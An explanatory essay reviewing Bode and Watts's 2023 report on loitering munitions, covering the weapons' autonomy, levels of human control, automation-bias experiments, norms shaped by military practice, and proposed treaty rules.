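# Bode and Watts's 2023 report on loitering munitions, autonomy and human control

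## The report and the weapons it studies

A loitering munition is an expendable uncrewed aircraft that can stay in the air over an area, detect a target with its sensors, then crash into it and explode. Israeli companies began developing such weapons in the 1980s to destroy air defence radars. By mid-2022 manufacturers in almost 24 states were producing them, more than twice as many as in 2017, and armies were also using them against tanks, trucks and soldiers. In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023), Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts examine what this spread has done to human control over the use of force. They argue that this control has weakened, although manufacturers present most of these weapons as controlled by a person.

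Bode is an associate professor at the Center for War Studies of the University of Southern Denmark, where she leads AutoNorms, a project on how autonomous weapons may change international norms on the use of force. Watts was a research fellow at Royal Holloway, University of London, at the time of the report. The 72-page report is dated May 2023. Royal Holloway's catalogue lists it under 7 June, and the Center for War Studies announced it in a notice dated 8 June, *Loitering Munitions Unpredictability*. The Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust and the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme (through AutoNorms) funded the work, and the Leverhulme Trust paid for Watts's revisions.

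The Center published the report with Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works for tighter rules on weapons. Several of the report's central definitions come from Article 36's papers. Bode and Watts say openly that they want a legal obligation of human control and that their research is meant to support a treaty on autonomy in weapons.

The report continues a study of 28 air defence systems that Bode and Watts published in February 2021 with Drone Wars UK, a British group that monitors military drones. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode (2021) reported that at least 89 states had air defence systems, and that over decades designers had automated one task after another. The operators had little left to do, and what remained was close to impossible because they did not understand how the system chose its targets, knew too little about the situation around them and had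 no time to think. Bode and Watts also examined well-known failures, including the shooting down of the Ukrainian airliner PS752 in January 2020. They argued more broadly that when many states operate weapons in this way, a reduced human role comes to be accepted as appropriate, a norm that no government has ever argued for in a negotiation.

The 2023 report extends an argument about air defence systems to loitering munitions. Air defence systems usually stay in one place, guard a base or a warship and fire at military objects, while loitering munitions travel, search and attack a wider range of targets. Bode and Watts argue that the gradual addition of sensors and targeting software has set precedents for how little human control counts as acceptable, and that nobody has openly scrutinised those precedents. They make this claim with varying certainty. In the executive summary, they write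 that control "already appears" to have diminished, while in the introduction they write both that it "may" diminish and that it already has.

They sort their worries into three areas:

- People are less certain when and where force will fall, and how far an operator controls a particular attack.
- Newer models target human beings, and manufacturers advertise many of them for use in towns.
- The strike may land anywhere within a large area, so the weapons may have indiscriminate effects.

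### What makes a munition loiter

The idea of the loitering munition grew out of the contest between jet aircraft and surface-to-air missiles. Such missiles brought down more than 200 American aircraft in Vietnam, the journalist Kelsey Atherton writes in Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*. The United States responded with "Wild Weasel" flights, in which one aircraft exposed itself to a missile battery so that others could locate and strike the battery. A loitering munition searches for a target and strikes it by itself, with no crew at risk. It suits targets that an attacker can locate only roughly, such as mobile radars.

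Like a guided missile, a loitering munition can home in on its target and is destroyed in the attack, but it has longer to search. A homing missile has only minutes to find a target near the place its crew aimed at. The Brookings article compares two weapons used against air defence sites. HARM, an American missile, has about 4.5 minutes between launch and detonation and a range of about 55 miles. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, can search for 2.5 hours and cover more than 300 miles. Bode and Watts, following the manufacturer, give the Harpy nine hours. Different versions of the weapon may explain the difference, but even at 2.5 hours, the Harpy can search for more than thirty times as long as HARM flies. Operators can also call off many loitering munitions mid-attack and recover some unexploded.

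An armed drone such as the American MQ-9 Reaper also circles and watches, often for much longer. But the Reaper fires missiles and flies home, whereas a loitering munition has a built-in warhead, so the two differ in price. Bode and Watts cite about $32 million for some versions of the Reaper and about $140,000 for one of its Hellfire missiles. They put the Switchblade 300, a small American loitering munition, at probably around $50,000. Good sensors and protection against jamming can make other models expensive. The cheaper ones give an infantry platoon its own air weapon, and an army can afford to launch many at once.

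Loitering munitions are hardest to distinguish from one-way attack drones. Russia has launched large numbers of the Iranian-designed Shahed-136 at Ukraine, and the press often calls it a loitering munition. Like one, it destroys itself on impact. But it flies to preloaded satellite coordinates and hits fixed targets, though some analysts suggest it can receive new coordinates on the way. Bode and Watts leave it out of their catalogue of 24 weapons because it was not designed to loiter and they had little reliable data on its technology. They still discuss its use in Ukraine to give a fuller picture.

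The exclusion makes sense given what they want to study. A person who enters the coordinates has chosen the place of the strike before launch, whatever else may be wrong with the attack. But many true loitering munitions can also fly to preset coordinates, so the distinction is based on what a weapon can do, which may not be how it is used in a given attack.

### Autonomous weapons and target profiles

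Some loitering munitions are autonomous weapon systems (AWS). An AWS is a weapon that, once activated, applies force when its sensor data match a target profile, without a human assessing the match. A target profile is a pattern of sensor data that the weapon treats as representing a target, such as a radar signal in a certain frequency band or the shape of a tank.

A target profile only approximates what the user means to hit. According to Bode and Watts, most recognition software is reliable only for large, clearly specified objects such as tanks and radar installations. Clutter, weather and decoys make it less reliable. Telling a combatant from a civilian is far harder, because a person's legal status depends on context.

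This definition of AWS comes from Article 36. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which watches over the law of armed conflict, defines them slightly differently, as weapons that "can select and engage" targets after activation with no more input from a person. The two definitions are equivalent for a weapon with a single mode of operation. They can differ for a weapon with a latent capability, meaning a technical ability to find and strike targets without a human, whether or not anyone uses it. Article 36's definition concerns a weapon in use, so an unused ability would not count, but the word "can" in the ICRC's definition might cover it.

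Bode and Watts are not wholly consistent in how they define an autonomous weapon system (AWS). At one point they define it by what it can do, but they classify loitering munitions by how the weapon is operating. A munition that needs human approval for each strike does not necessarily qualify as an AWS, while the same model does qualify when it strikes without approval.

On either definition, AWS are not new. The ICRC (2026) notes that armed forces already use them against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. An AWS also does not need artificial intelligence. Bode and Watts cite the landmine as an obvious earlier case of a sensor reducing human control over force.

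Engineers often separate automation from autonomy. An automated machine runs through a fixed sequence, doing B when A happens. An autonomous one can take any of several courses to reach a goal. Bode and Watts call drawing a sharp line between the two "perhaps futile". Usage differs from field to field and is political. A government may use "automation" for something others would call autonomy, because the word sounds familiar and predictable. Manufacturers may play up autonomy in their marketing and play it down before the United Nations.

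The distinction between automation and autonomy also reveals little about whether a human assesses the target. The Harpy is the standard example of an autonomous weapon, yet it behaves much like a script, attacking if a signal falls within the set band and returning to its search if the signal stops. Someone could fairly call that automation, but still no human would be assessing the target.

Bode and Watts therefore prefer an umbrella term, here "sensor-based targeting", for finding and selecting targets with sensors and software, whether the technology counts as automated, autonomous or AI. In *Loitering munitions*, a summary for the ICRC's blog, Bode and Watts (2023) note that some loitering munitions may do without such technology to keep production costs down.

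Such a broad term could obscure the fact that a weapon can be highly autonomous in flight and still leave the choice of target entirely to a person. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, whom the report quotes, observes that the "autonomy" in a sales brochure often consists of flight corrections on the way to a target that a person has identified. Bode and Watts therefore distinguish mobility functions from targeting functions. Mobility functions steer the aircraft, take it along a route or keep it on a moving target. Targeting functions search for an object, identify it and strike it.

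### Five levels of human control

Bode and Watts adapt a scale from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey to describe the person's part in an attack. It runs from full human deliberation to none, and they add the familiar labels of a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop.

| Level | Who does what | Label |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | A person deliberates about the particular target, often after looking at it, and then starts the attack | In the loop |
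| (b) | The system produces a list of targets and a person chooses from it | In the loop |
| (c) | The system identifies a target and a person approves the attack | On the loop |
| (d) | The system selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack | On the loop |
| (e) | The system selects targets by a pre-programmed profile and attacks without direct human involvement | Out of the loop |

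Levels (c) and (d) share a label, but the difference between them is important. If the operator does nothing, because of doubt, distraction or a jammed radio link, the attack goes ahead at level (d) but not at level (c).

Manufacturers advertise most loitering munitions as having a human "in the loop". Bode and Watts explain this as a requirement that operators authorise strikes against targets the system has designated, which on their own scale is level (c), a human "on the loop". The advertised phrase can therefore describe both an operator who searches an area and chooses a target and one who approves a target the software suggests.

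### The Harpy and the Harop from launch to impact

Two weapons made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), the Harpy and the Harop, show what the levels mean in practice. The Harpy dates from the 1980s and 1990s. Its successor, the Harop, went into development in the late 1990s, and IAI first showed it publicly in 2009. Both weigh about 130 kilograms, and IAI advertises an endurance of nine hours for each. They differ in their sensors and in what the operator can do after launch.

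The Harpy has a radio-frequency seeker but no camera. Before launch, people decide where it will search and which frequency bands will count as a match. It then flies to its loitering area along a programmed route or by GPS and listens for radars. When a signal matches, the Harpy can home in on the source and destroy it without the operator's direct supervision. Drawing on the military analyst Paul Scharre, the report explains that people decide to destroy any enemy radar within a general area and period. The specific radar attacked depends on what the seeker picks up.

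As a limited safeguard, the Harpy can automatically break off its attack and resume its search if the radar goes silent. But only the loss of the signal can trigger this. If an ambulance stopped beside the radar, the signal would not change and the seeker would not detect the ambulance.

The Harop also flies by itself to a holding area that its operators have set before launch, and circles there. It has a daylight and infrared camera, however, and a two-way data link that sends the picture to a ground control station. In IAI's account, the operator directs the munition to the target area, selects a target on the video image and orders the attack. The Harop then tracks the target, dives and explodes on impact. The operator can abort the dive and attack again later with the same munition. From this description Bode and Watts derive four points at which a person can intervene:

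1. Before the search, by choosing the launch site or the area in which the munition will loiter.
2. During the flight, by redirecting the munition to a different area.
3. Before the attack, by inspecting the target and judging whether force is appropriate.
4. During the attack, by calling it off if the situation on the ground changes.

The operator of the original Harpy chooses only the area, so the weapon is at level (e) on the scale, out of the loop. The Harop, used as IAI describes, is at level (a) because a person looks at a particular target and decides to attack it. If software proposed the target and the operator only approved it, the level would be (c).

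Neither weapon's level is certain, because both may have more than one mode. IAI developed a data link for the Harpy in the early 2000s that lets an operator designate targets from a distance. One analyst describes the Harop as a weapon that homes in on radars autonomously, which would put it at level (e) with the Harpy. Bode and Watts think the Harop may be technically able to strike without human assessment while its users keep a person in the loop.

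How armies operate the two weapons is not publicly known. Bode and Watts could not verify whether, or when, anyone has used either weapon in an autonomous or a manual mode. Brochures describe what a weapon can do, but the rules of engagement, which would show what its operators are allowed to do, are not public. Azerbaijan has used the Harop in combat, but the published evidence does not show how much the operators decided in each strike.

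## How loitering can weaken human control

Bode and Watts think that loitering can weaken human control even when a person must approve each strike.

### Three dimensions of control

Bode and Watts take their picture of human control from two publications of 2020. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote one with the ICRC, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, wrote the other. Both divide control into three dimensions:

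- The technological dimension covers what designers build into the weapon, such as limits on the types of target it can attack.
- The situational dimension covers limits on where, when and for how long the weapon operates.
- The decision-making dimension covers how a person supervises and judges particular attacks. It includes whether that person understands which objects, intended or not, would match the target profile.

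The radar frequencies that count as a match for the Harpy belong to the technological dimension of human control, and its loitering area belongs to the situational dimension. The original Harpy allows almost no human control in the decision-making dimension, because nobody assesses the radar it has found.

Both publications hold that adequate control needs measures in all three dimensions. Bode and Watts study only the situational and decision-making dimensions, because too little is public about the weapons' technical capabilities and the rules of engagement. This explanation is only partly convincing, since secret rules of engagement hamper the study of decision-making at least as much as the study of technology. Bode and Watts also cannot leave technology out entirely, because their objection to weapons that target people is an objection to a kind of target profile, which is a matter of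 design.

### Technical and operational predictability

A weapon is technically predictable if it performs its task as accurately and reliably as it did in tests or earlier use. Its operational predictability is the degree to which people can anticipate its individual actions in a given environment. Bode and Watts take this distinction from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel.

A seeker that recognises a certain model of tank in every test is technically predictable. But if its user does not know how many such tanks are in the search area, or who is beside them, the user cannot say which tank the weapon will strike or whom the explosion will hurt. Operational predictability falls as the task and surroundings become more complex, and as more systems interact.

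Machine learning can reduce both kinds of predictability. Software trained on examples may fail where the surroundings differ from those in its training data, and software that keeps learning during a mission may acquire behaviour that nobody has tested. But Bode and Watts found references to AI for only two of the munitions they catalogued, so most of their argument cannot depend on it.

### The argument and its premises

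Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A person who launches a loitering munition need not know exactly what it will strike, when or where.
2. The larger the area and the longer the flight, the harder it is to foresee the outcome.
3. A person who cannot foresee the outcome cannot properly judge whether the attack is lawful.
4. Human control over the particular attack may therefore be nominal.

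To pass the legal judgement in step 3, an attack must be militarily necessary and must distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. The civilian harm it can be expected to cause must also not be excessive compared with the military advantage. These judgements all depend on the circumstances at a particular time and place.

Step 1 is hardly controversial, since loitering munitions are designed to find targets whose location the user knows only roughly. The user usually knows the type of target, such as tanks or radars, but not the individual object.

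For step 2, Bode and Watts cite Article 36, which holds that a greater area and a longer period of "independent operation" reduce predictability and so reduce control. The word "independent" is important because a munition that circles for six hours while an operator watches its video is not operating independently in the same sense as a Harpy.

A comparison with older weapons supports this step in the argument. In *Increasing complexity*, a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, Kayser and Pletsch (2023) explain why automatic air defence guns such as the Goalkeeper and Phalanx have caused less legal and ethical concern. Such a gun stays in one place, and its user is beside it and can see the situation change and switch it off. Its targets are also simple, since it fires only at projectiles in the sky. A loitering munition may be far from its user, and one used against people or trucks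 also has more complex targets.

Further support comes from Robert Work, US Deputy Secretary of Defense from 2014 to 2017, who disagrees with much of the case for stricter control. His *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) recounts the history of LOCAAS, an American weapon for finding mobile missile launchers. The weapon passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders judged the risk of unintended attacks too high, especially as the search area or mission length grew. A data link could have solved the problem, but it would have added cost and given an enemy something new to attack.

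### How large the area is

The anti-personnel and anti-armour munitions in Bode and Watts's catalogue have ranges of 5 to 50 km and can stay in the air for 15 minutes to six hours. Bode and Watts infer that a strike might occur anywhere within a radius of up to 50 km. A circle with a 5 km radius covers about 79 square km, while one with a 50 km radius covers about 7,850 square km.

These figures describe reach, but a munition does not search everything it can reach, because fuel burned on the way out is no longer available for searching. LOCAAS could fly out 70 miles (113 km), which gives a circle of almost 40,000 square km. At that distance it could search a box of 62 square miles (about 160 square km), or 0.4% of the circle, though it could search more if the targets were closer. The ratio will differ for other weapons, but a circle drawn from a brochure's range figure can greatly overstate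 the area searched.

The user can also narrow the area by setting its boundaries. The user still can't be sure what the munition will encounter inside them, and that uncertainty depends on flight time as well as the size of the area. The information the user had at launch is 15 minutes old by the end of the shortest flights and six hours old by the end of the longest. A road that was empty at launch may be full of people by the time the munition finds a truck there.

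Requiring an operator to approve each strike removes much of the remaining uncertainty. The operator of a Harop may not know at launch what it will hit, but does know when choosing a target on the video. Approval therefore allows the legal judgement to be made later, with more recent information. Without it, the launch is the last human decision, and the user must foresee everything that could follow. Steps 1 to 3 therefore make a strong case against using loitering munitions autonomously. The conclusion applies to supervised ones, the kind most manufacturers advertise, only if approval is a weak safeguard.

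### People as targets

Uncertainty about whom a weapon will strike depends heavily on the type of target it is set to detect. Lawyers class a tank as a military objective by nature. Civilians seldom drive tanks, so an object that matches a tank's profile is very probably a lawful target at any time. But a bridge becomes a military objective only through its location, purpose or use.

A person's status is even less stable because, as Kayser and Pletsch point out, it can change with that person's conduct. A soldier who is surrendering, or too badly wounded to fight, is *hors de combat* ("out of the fight"), and attacking that soldier is unlawful. But the soldier's body heat, outline and uniform may not have changed, so a target profile based on them would still match. Better sensors might detect raised hands or a dropped rifle, but someone would still have to interpret these signs.

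Bode and Watts add a moral objection that would hold even if recognition became very good. A person about to kill can show mercy, though many do not, and a weapon that fires whenever the data match removes that possibility. Kayser and Pletsch similarly argue that attacking people based on a simplified profile violates human dignity. These objections concern weapons that strike people without human approval. They do not apply in the same way to a munition whose operator picks out a soldier on the screen, though that operator still has to distinguish fighters from civilians, sometimes using a small, shaky picture.

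All of this is harder in cities, where buildings hide people from the sensors, civilians and fighters move through the same streets, and the scene keeps changing. Software is also more likely to encounter something there that it wasn't tested on. Bode and Watts predict that as machines get better at recognising military vehicles in the open, armies facing them will have more reason to hide among "clutter", which is plentiful in towns. Weapons that work best in open country could thus indirectly help push the fighting towards civilians.

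### Wide area effects

Bode and Watts use the phrase "wide area effects" in two senses. They borrow it from the debate about explosive weapons in towns, where it covers harm from inaccurate rockets and very large bombs.

A loitering munition may cause harm anywhere in a wide area because its point of impact is uncertain at launch. Bode and Watts compare this with the spread of an inaccurate weapon. The comparison is useful but loose, because an unguided rocket may miss the place its crew aimed at, while a loitering munition may very accurately hit an object that no person chose. The result could be equally bad for civilians nearby, but the remedies differ. Better guidance would help with the rocket's inaccuracy but not with how the loitering munition's target is chosen.

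In the other sense, a single explosion affects a wide area. The Turkish Kargu-2 and the Russian Lancet-3 can reportedly carry thermobaric warheads, which are fuel-air explosives with a larger blast than ordinary ones. Bode and Watts cite a Human Rights Watch estimate that such blasts are 12 to 16 times as destructive as conventional high explosive against targets with large surfaces. Although the warheads are small (at most 1.3 kg for the Kargu-2 and 3 kg for the Lancet), Bode and Watts consider them more dangerous than conventional warheads to civilians and to places such as hospitals and schools. They concede that the harm depends on the rules of engagement and on what weapon an army would have used instead.

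A large blast makes a mistaken choice of target more harmful, but it does not itself reduce human control, since a thermobaric shell that a gun crew aims by hand also produces one. The two munitions particularly worry Bode and Watts because they are also the only ones in the catalogue that may use AI in targeting.

### The case for precision

Loitering can also improve control. An operator gains time to look, wait until a street is clear and, with many models, call off the attack. A mortar crew cannot stop or redirect a shell after firing it. Dan Gettinger and Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote one of the best-known studies of these weapons, suggest that loitering may therefore help an army tell fighters from civilians better than it could with mortars, rockets or small missiles.

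Bode and Watts reply that manufacturers have a commercial interest in the language of precision, and that loitering munitions bring "more generalized decision-making in targeting" and uncertainty about where the strike will land. The point about generalised decisions is a good answer to Gettinger and Michel for a munition that selects its own target, but not where an operator watches the target and can abort. In the latter case, civilians may be safer if the army would otherwise have shelled the street, but in more danger if it would otherwise have held fire because it had no other weapon that could reach the target.

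Work makes a broader case for precision. Half of the American bombs dropped on Germany in the Second World War fell more than 3,300 feet (about a kilometre) from their targets. Guided weapons now miss by tens of feet or less and can carry smaller warheads. Work fears that a blanket rule requiring real-time supervision would drive commanders back to less precise weapons. The main example is a bomb that releases 40 small submunitions over a group of vehicles. They strike within seconds, so approving each one individually would require 40 operators.

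But the example is very different from loitering. In the example, a person has already chosen the group of vehicles and has no time to intervene. A loitering munition stays in the air for minutes or hours, during which a person could check the target. Work himself treats weapons that search an area as riskier than weapons aimed at a chosen group.

Work also points out that people misidentify targets. In an analysis of American operations in Afghanistan, misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused, and human operators made most of those errors. Human approval therefore does not guarantee a correct identification, but these errors do not show that software would do better at the same task. Work expects AI to improve identification in "certain domains, such as air defense and air combat", where the task does not involve telling combatants from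 civilians on foot.

### Why approval may not restore control

The case against supervised munitions rests largely on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. People may follow a wrong suggestion, or overlook something because the system raised no alarm. Bode and Watts fear that operators who approve targets under stress will trust the system uncritically, or will know too little about the surroundings to doubt it. Manufacturers' advertisements tend to show calm people at tidy control stations, but a soldier who carries a small munition in a backpack uses it near the front, perhaps under fire.

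One operator may also have to watch several weapons. WB Group, which makes the Warmate munition, claims that one person can "effectively control" up to ten of them in a coordinated attack. If three of the ten find possible targets at once, the operator can give each at most a third of their attention. As with air defence systems, automation leaves the operator with fewer tasks but makes the job harder, because the operator must judge when the system is wrong.

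In their report, Bode and Watts had to rely on older research into automation bias, much of it from other fields. Two later experiments resemble targeting more closely, but their results differ considerably.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, put volunteers through a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 trials, a participant saw eight images of places for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. After the participant answered, a robot gave its opinion, and the participant could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, and its opinions were random.

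In a laboratory experiment with 135 people, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed, and their accuracy in those cases fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. In an online version with 423 people, participants reversed it in 67.3% of such cases, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. Participants changed their answer less often when they had first identified civilians than when they had first identified enemies, so they did not treat the exercise as just a game. The task measured what people do when they are unsure and cannot check. The participants were not soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task did not imitate real military procedures.

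In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, using the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, sometimes wrong, from an AI system or a human analyst, and could revise their answer.

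The main comparison used AI advice in the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the advice. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all these trials, and the public in 9.0%. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues estimate the rates at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Both groups made the opposite mistake far more often, rejecting correct advice in about 44% to 45% of trials.

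People can also die when operators wrongly override an automated system. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

The cadets' results are encouraging, but they do not isolate the effect of military training. The cadets knew more about AI than the public did and were better at the task in practice rounds. The public also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets. The experiment did not test whether people miss a danger when the system gives no warning, or how they behave under fire.

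The two experiments' results probably differ partly because of what participants could check. In Holbrook and colleagues' task, the evidence had disappeared and people relied on the robot. In the easier rounds of the aircraft task, the evidence was still on the screen. If this carries over to loitering munitions, approval should give the most control when an operator has a clear view of a tank and enough time, and the least when software flags a half-hidden person in a busy street. Neither experiment used loitering munitions, so this remains an inference. It supports a narrower conclusion than Bode and Watts sometimes suggest: approval can become nominal, but how easily depends on the target, how clearly the operator can see it and the time available.

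### Disputes over "meaningful human control"

The whole argument relies on a standard of meaningful human control, but Bode and Watts acknowledge that people understand human control in many competing ways. Kayser and Pletsch say that the definition matters more than the term. Under their definition, the user should know what might trigger the weapon, understand the place where it will operate, and be able to limit its area, duration and types of target. The user does not need to know how the software works, just as a driver does not need to understand a combustion engine.

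Some critics find a focus on the operator too narrow. Many governments want human control to extend over a weapon's development, deployment and use. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research includes political, strategic and operational decisions in the process, as well as the tactical one. On this view, a commander who restricts a munition to a small area without civilians has exercised a good deal of control before any operator sees a target. Bode and Watts's situational dimension covers part of this, but in their conclusions they repeatedly return to the "specific targeting decision".

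The United States uses a different standard. Since 2012 a Pentagon directive has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Work says critics are mistaken to read the directive as requiring a human in or on the loop. Work considers the standard met when the weapon's choice of target is part of a sequence tied directly to a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack. Work also insists that whoever authorises the attack must have enough information about the weapon, the target and any civilians in the area.

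Both sides agree that a person must be able to foresee the consequences, but they disagree about which decision that person has to make. Under Work's principles, a Harpy sent into a well-chosen area could satisfy the standard at launch. For Bode and Watts it could not, because nobody judges the particular radar and its surroundings at the moment of the strike.

The American phrase is not obviously clearer than the competing one. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it has lacked a clear definition. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would make it more specific. Weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or stop them, and record how they selected targets. A munition without a data link, like LOCAAS or the original Harpy, could hardly meet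 those requirements.

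## From battlefield practice to proposed rules

Bode and Watts want a treaty partly because they think military practice settles what counts as acceptable human control before diplomats discuss it. They had earlier made the same argument about air defence systems.

### Norms that grow from practice

Bode set out the theory in a 2023 article in the *European Journal of International Relations*. The article's title contrasts "practice-based" with "public-deliberative" normativity. Public-deliberative norms come from open argument, for example when diplomats negotiate a text. Practice-based norms grow out of what people do when they design, buy and operate weapons. In *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, Bode (2025) makes a similar distinction between legal and social norms. Legal norms range from treaties to voluntary declarations, while social norms are ideas of appropriate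 behaviour that people rarely write down or discuss in public.

States have endorsed human control several times, but only in general terms. The principles from UN expert talks in Geneva in 2019 refer to "human-machine interaction". At a summit in The Hague in 2023, 57 states called for human oversight of military AI, and under an American declaration from the same year, senior officials should oversee it "effectively and appropriately". These phrases don't specify how much an operator must know or how much time the operator needs. Bode argues that these requirements are set through practice instead.

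Air defence systems are the oldest example. Designers began to automate them in the 1960s because crews seemed too slow to stop low-flying anti-ship missiles. But a person was still in or on the loop, so armies could regard these systems as under human control. Bode sees loitering munitions as a continuation of this trend. Decision support systems, which suggest targets or courses of action to commanders, extend it to earlier stages of an attack. Bode wants policymakers to choose the standard of human control explicitly instead of letting it develop unplanned.

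The theory is difficult to test because a norm and a habit can look the same from outside. Armies may give air defence crews only a few seconds to decide because an incoming missile leaves no more time, whatever they think is proper. Lawyers face a similar problem with customary international law, which requires both consistent state practice and evidence that states believe the law demands it. A social norm requires less, but there should still be some sign of approval or disapproval. For instance, officials might defend a low level of control as right or criticise armies that fall below it. They might also accept it for weapons that leave time for more control.

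There is some evidence that governments accept current practice as a standard. Bode and Watts report that some governments at the UN talks cite existing weapons as examples of "good practices". There is less evidence that low human control has spread beyond the cases where speed requires it. Operators of loitering munitions often have minutes to decide, so if armies let them approve strikes after a hasty glance, speed could not explain it. But Bode and Watts mostly document latent capabilities and uncertainty about what operators do, which does not establish that armies have accepted such hasty approval.

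A change in how the Turkish company STM describes its Kargu-2 is some evidence that the norm of human control is holding. STM had advertised the weapon as having an autonomous mode. After a UN panel reported in 2021 that the Kargu-2 had attacked people in Libya autonomously, STM said that operators fully perform its missions. A company is unlikely to drop a selling point unless it expects buyers or governments to object. But wording is easy to change, and the new description does not show that STM changed the weapon.

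Others have been more open about autonomy. Wahid Nawabi, head of the American manufacturer AeroVironment, said that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today". In January 2023 Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, called loitering munitions without a human in the loop "a logical and inevitable next step". The Ukrainian officer Yaroslav Honchar acknowledged a limit when he said, "We have not crossed this line yet".

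The rule that a person should approve each strike therefore still seems to have some force, at least in public statements. But Bode's claim is mostly about how much time and understanding that approval must involve. That standard could fall even if every army keeps a person in the loop, so STM's retreat does little to refute the claim.

### The six recommendations

Bode and Watts urge states to adopt binding rules on autonomy in weapons and make six recommendations. (In their conclusion they list training separately, which makes seven.)

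Bode and Watts want states to keep and strengthen real-time human assessment of each attack, to stop armies from using latent capabilities and to prevent approval from becoming a formality. They also want states to agree on what good control requires. At a minimum, operators should understand how the targeting system works and where it fails, know the situation on the ground, and be able to question what the system suggests. The main difficulty is that real-time assessment needs a data link, which an enemy can jam. Bode and Watts also extend the rule to "other weapons" with automated targeting. Read literally, that would include a ship's gun that has only seconds to hit a missile.

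Limits on a munition's flight time and area of operation would address the uncertainty that grows as it flies longer and farther. Bode and Watts add that a munition could deactivate or destroy itself if it loses contact with its operator, and could be designed so that it cannot attack people without authorisation. The recommendation contains no figures for the limits, and states would struggle to agree on any, because an hour over open sea may be safer than five minutes over a market. A flexible limit would avoid this problem but leave the decision with the commander, who already makes it.

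The proposed ban on machine learning in targeting also covers "other forms of unpredictable AI algorithms". Bode and Watts fear that nobody will be able to predict or explain the choices such software makes, or hold someone accountable for them. Because identification is a targeting function, the ban would apply even to software that only points out a possible tank to a human operator. Modern image recognition relies heavily on machine learning, and armies would be reluctant to give it up. A narrower rule could forbid only software that keeps learning during a mission. Armies could then test a fixed version beforehand, although it might still fail in unfamiliar surroundings.

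Loitering munitions that function as AWS should also not be used in populated areas, where sensors are most likely to confuse civilians with fighters. Manufacturers advertise 18 of the 24 munitions in the catalogue for use there. States would have to define "populated", since a front-line town may still have hundreds of residents after most have fled. Enforcing the rule would be even harder, because the same munition could lawfully strike a target in the town if an operator approved the attack but not if the software chose it. Investigators might not be able to tell from the wreckage which had happened.

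Bode and Watts would limit autonomous weapon systems (AWS) to targeting objects that are military by nature. They would ban AWS from targeting people because a person's legal status can change while the sensor data stay the same. The rule would restrict what the weapon looks for, but people could still die, since a tank has a crew. The rule would also exclude ordinary trucks and most buildings, which armies often want to attack.

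Finally, governments should publish more about how people control these weapons and how operators train. This would fill gaps that limited Bode and Watts's research, and would let outsiders check whether armies are putting operators in situations where they are likely to fail. Governments can reasonably object that technical details would help an enemy defeat the weapon, but that objection is weaker for general information about training.

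The recommendations overlap. If a person must assess every attack in real time, no loitering munition may function as an autonomous weapon system anywhere, so a separate ban for towns adds nothing. The later recommendations make more sense as a fallback for states that reject the first.

They also follow the ICRC's May 2021 position, which Bode and Watts quote. The ICRC called for bans on AWS whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and on AWS that target people. It would allow other AWS within limits on their targets, duration, area and scale, and on the situations in which armies use them. People would have to supervise them and be able to intervene in time.

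Bode and Watts are stricter than the ICRC. They would require a person to approve every strike, while the ICRC asks only for effective supervision. They would also ban all use of machine learning in targeting, whereas the ICRC would ban unpredictable weapons whatever technology they use. The ICRC's approach is better suited to a technology that changes quickly, but a ban on a named technique would leave less room for legal dispute.

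### The case for and against a treaty

Opponents of a treaty say existing law is enough. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said international humanitarian law fully applies to autonomous weapons and that it saw no convincing reason for more restrictions. It agreed that human control is important, but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. Russia also argued that these weapons could reduce the harm of war. The United States likewise prefers national controls that comply with existing law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a report in The Guardian.

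Existing law forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, but it does not specify how much a person must know about a particular target before a machine strikes it. Austria warned at the same meeting that states would each interpret the law in their own way. Bode's theory adds to this concern because it suggests that if states decide alone, practice will continue to set the standard. A treaty would help only if it were more specific than existing law, and one that merely required "appropriate" control would leave the same gap.

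Verification is a more practical problem. A munition that has both manual and autonomous modes looks the same in either, and Bode and Watts could not establish which mode armies had used for the Harpy and the Harop. Inspectors would need access to software and mission records, which armies guard closely. Supporters of the proposed rules can answer that the law of war has always contained rules that nobody can verify at the time, and that a clear rule still influences training, purchases and later trials. Tamper-resistant records of how a weapon chose its target would help, if states agreed to keep and share them.

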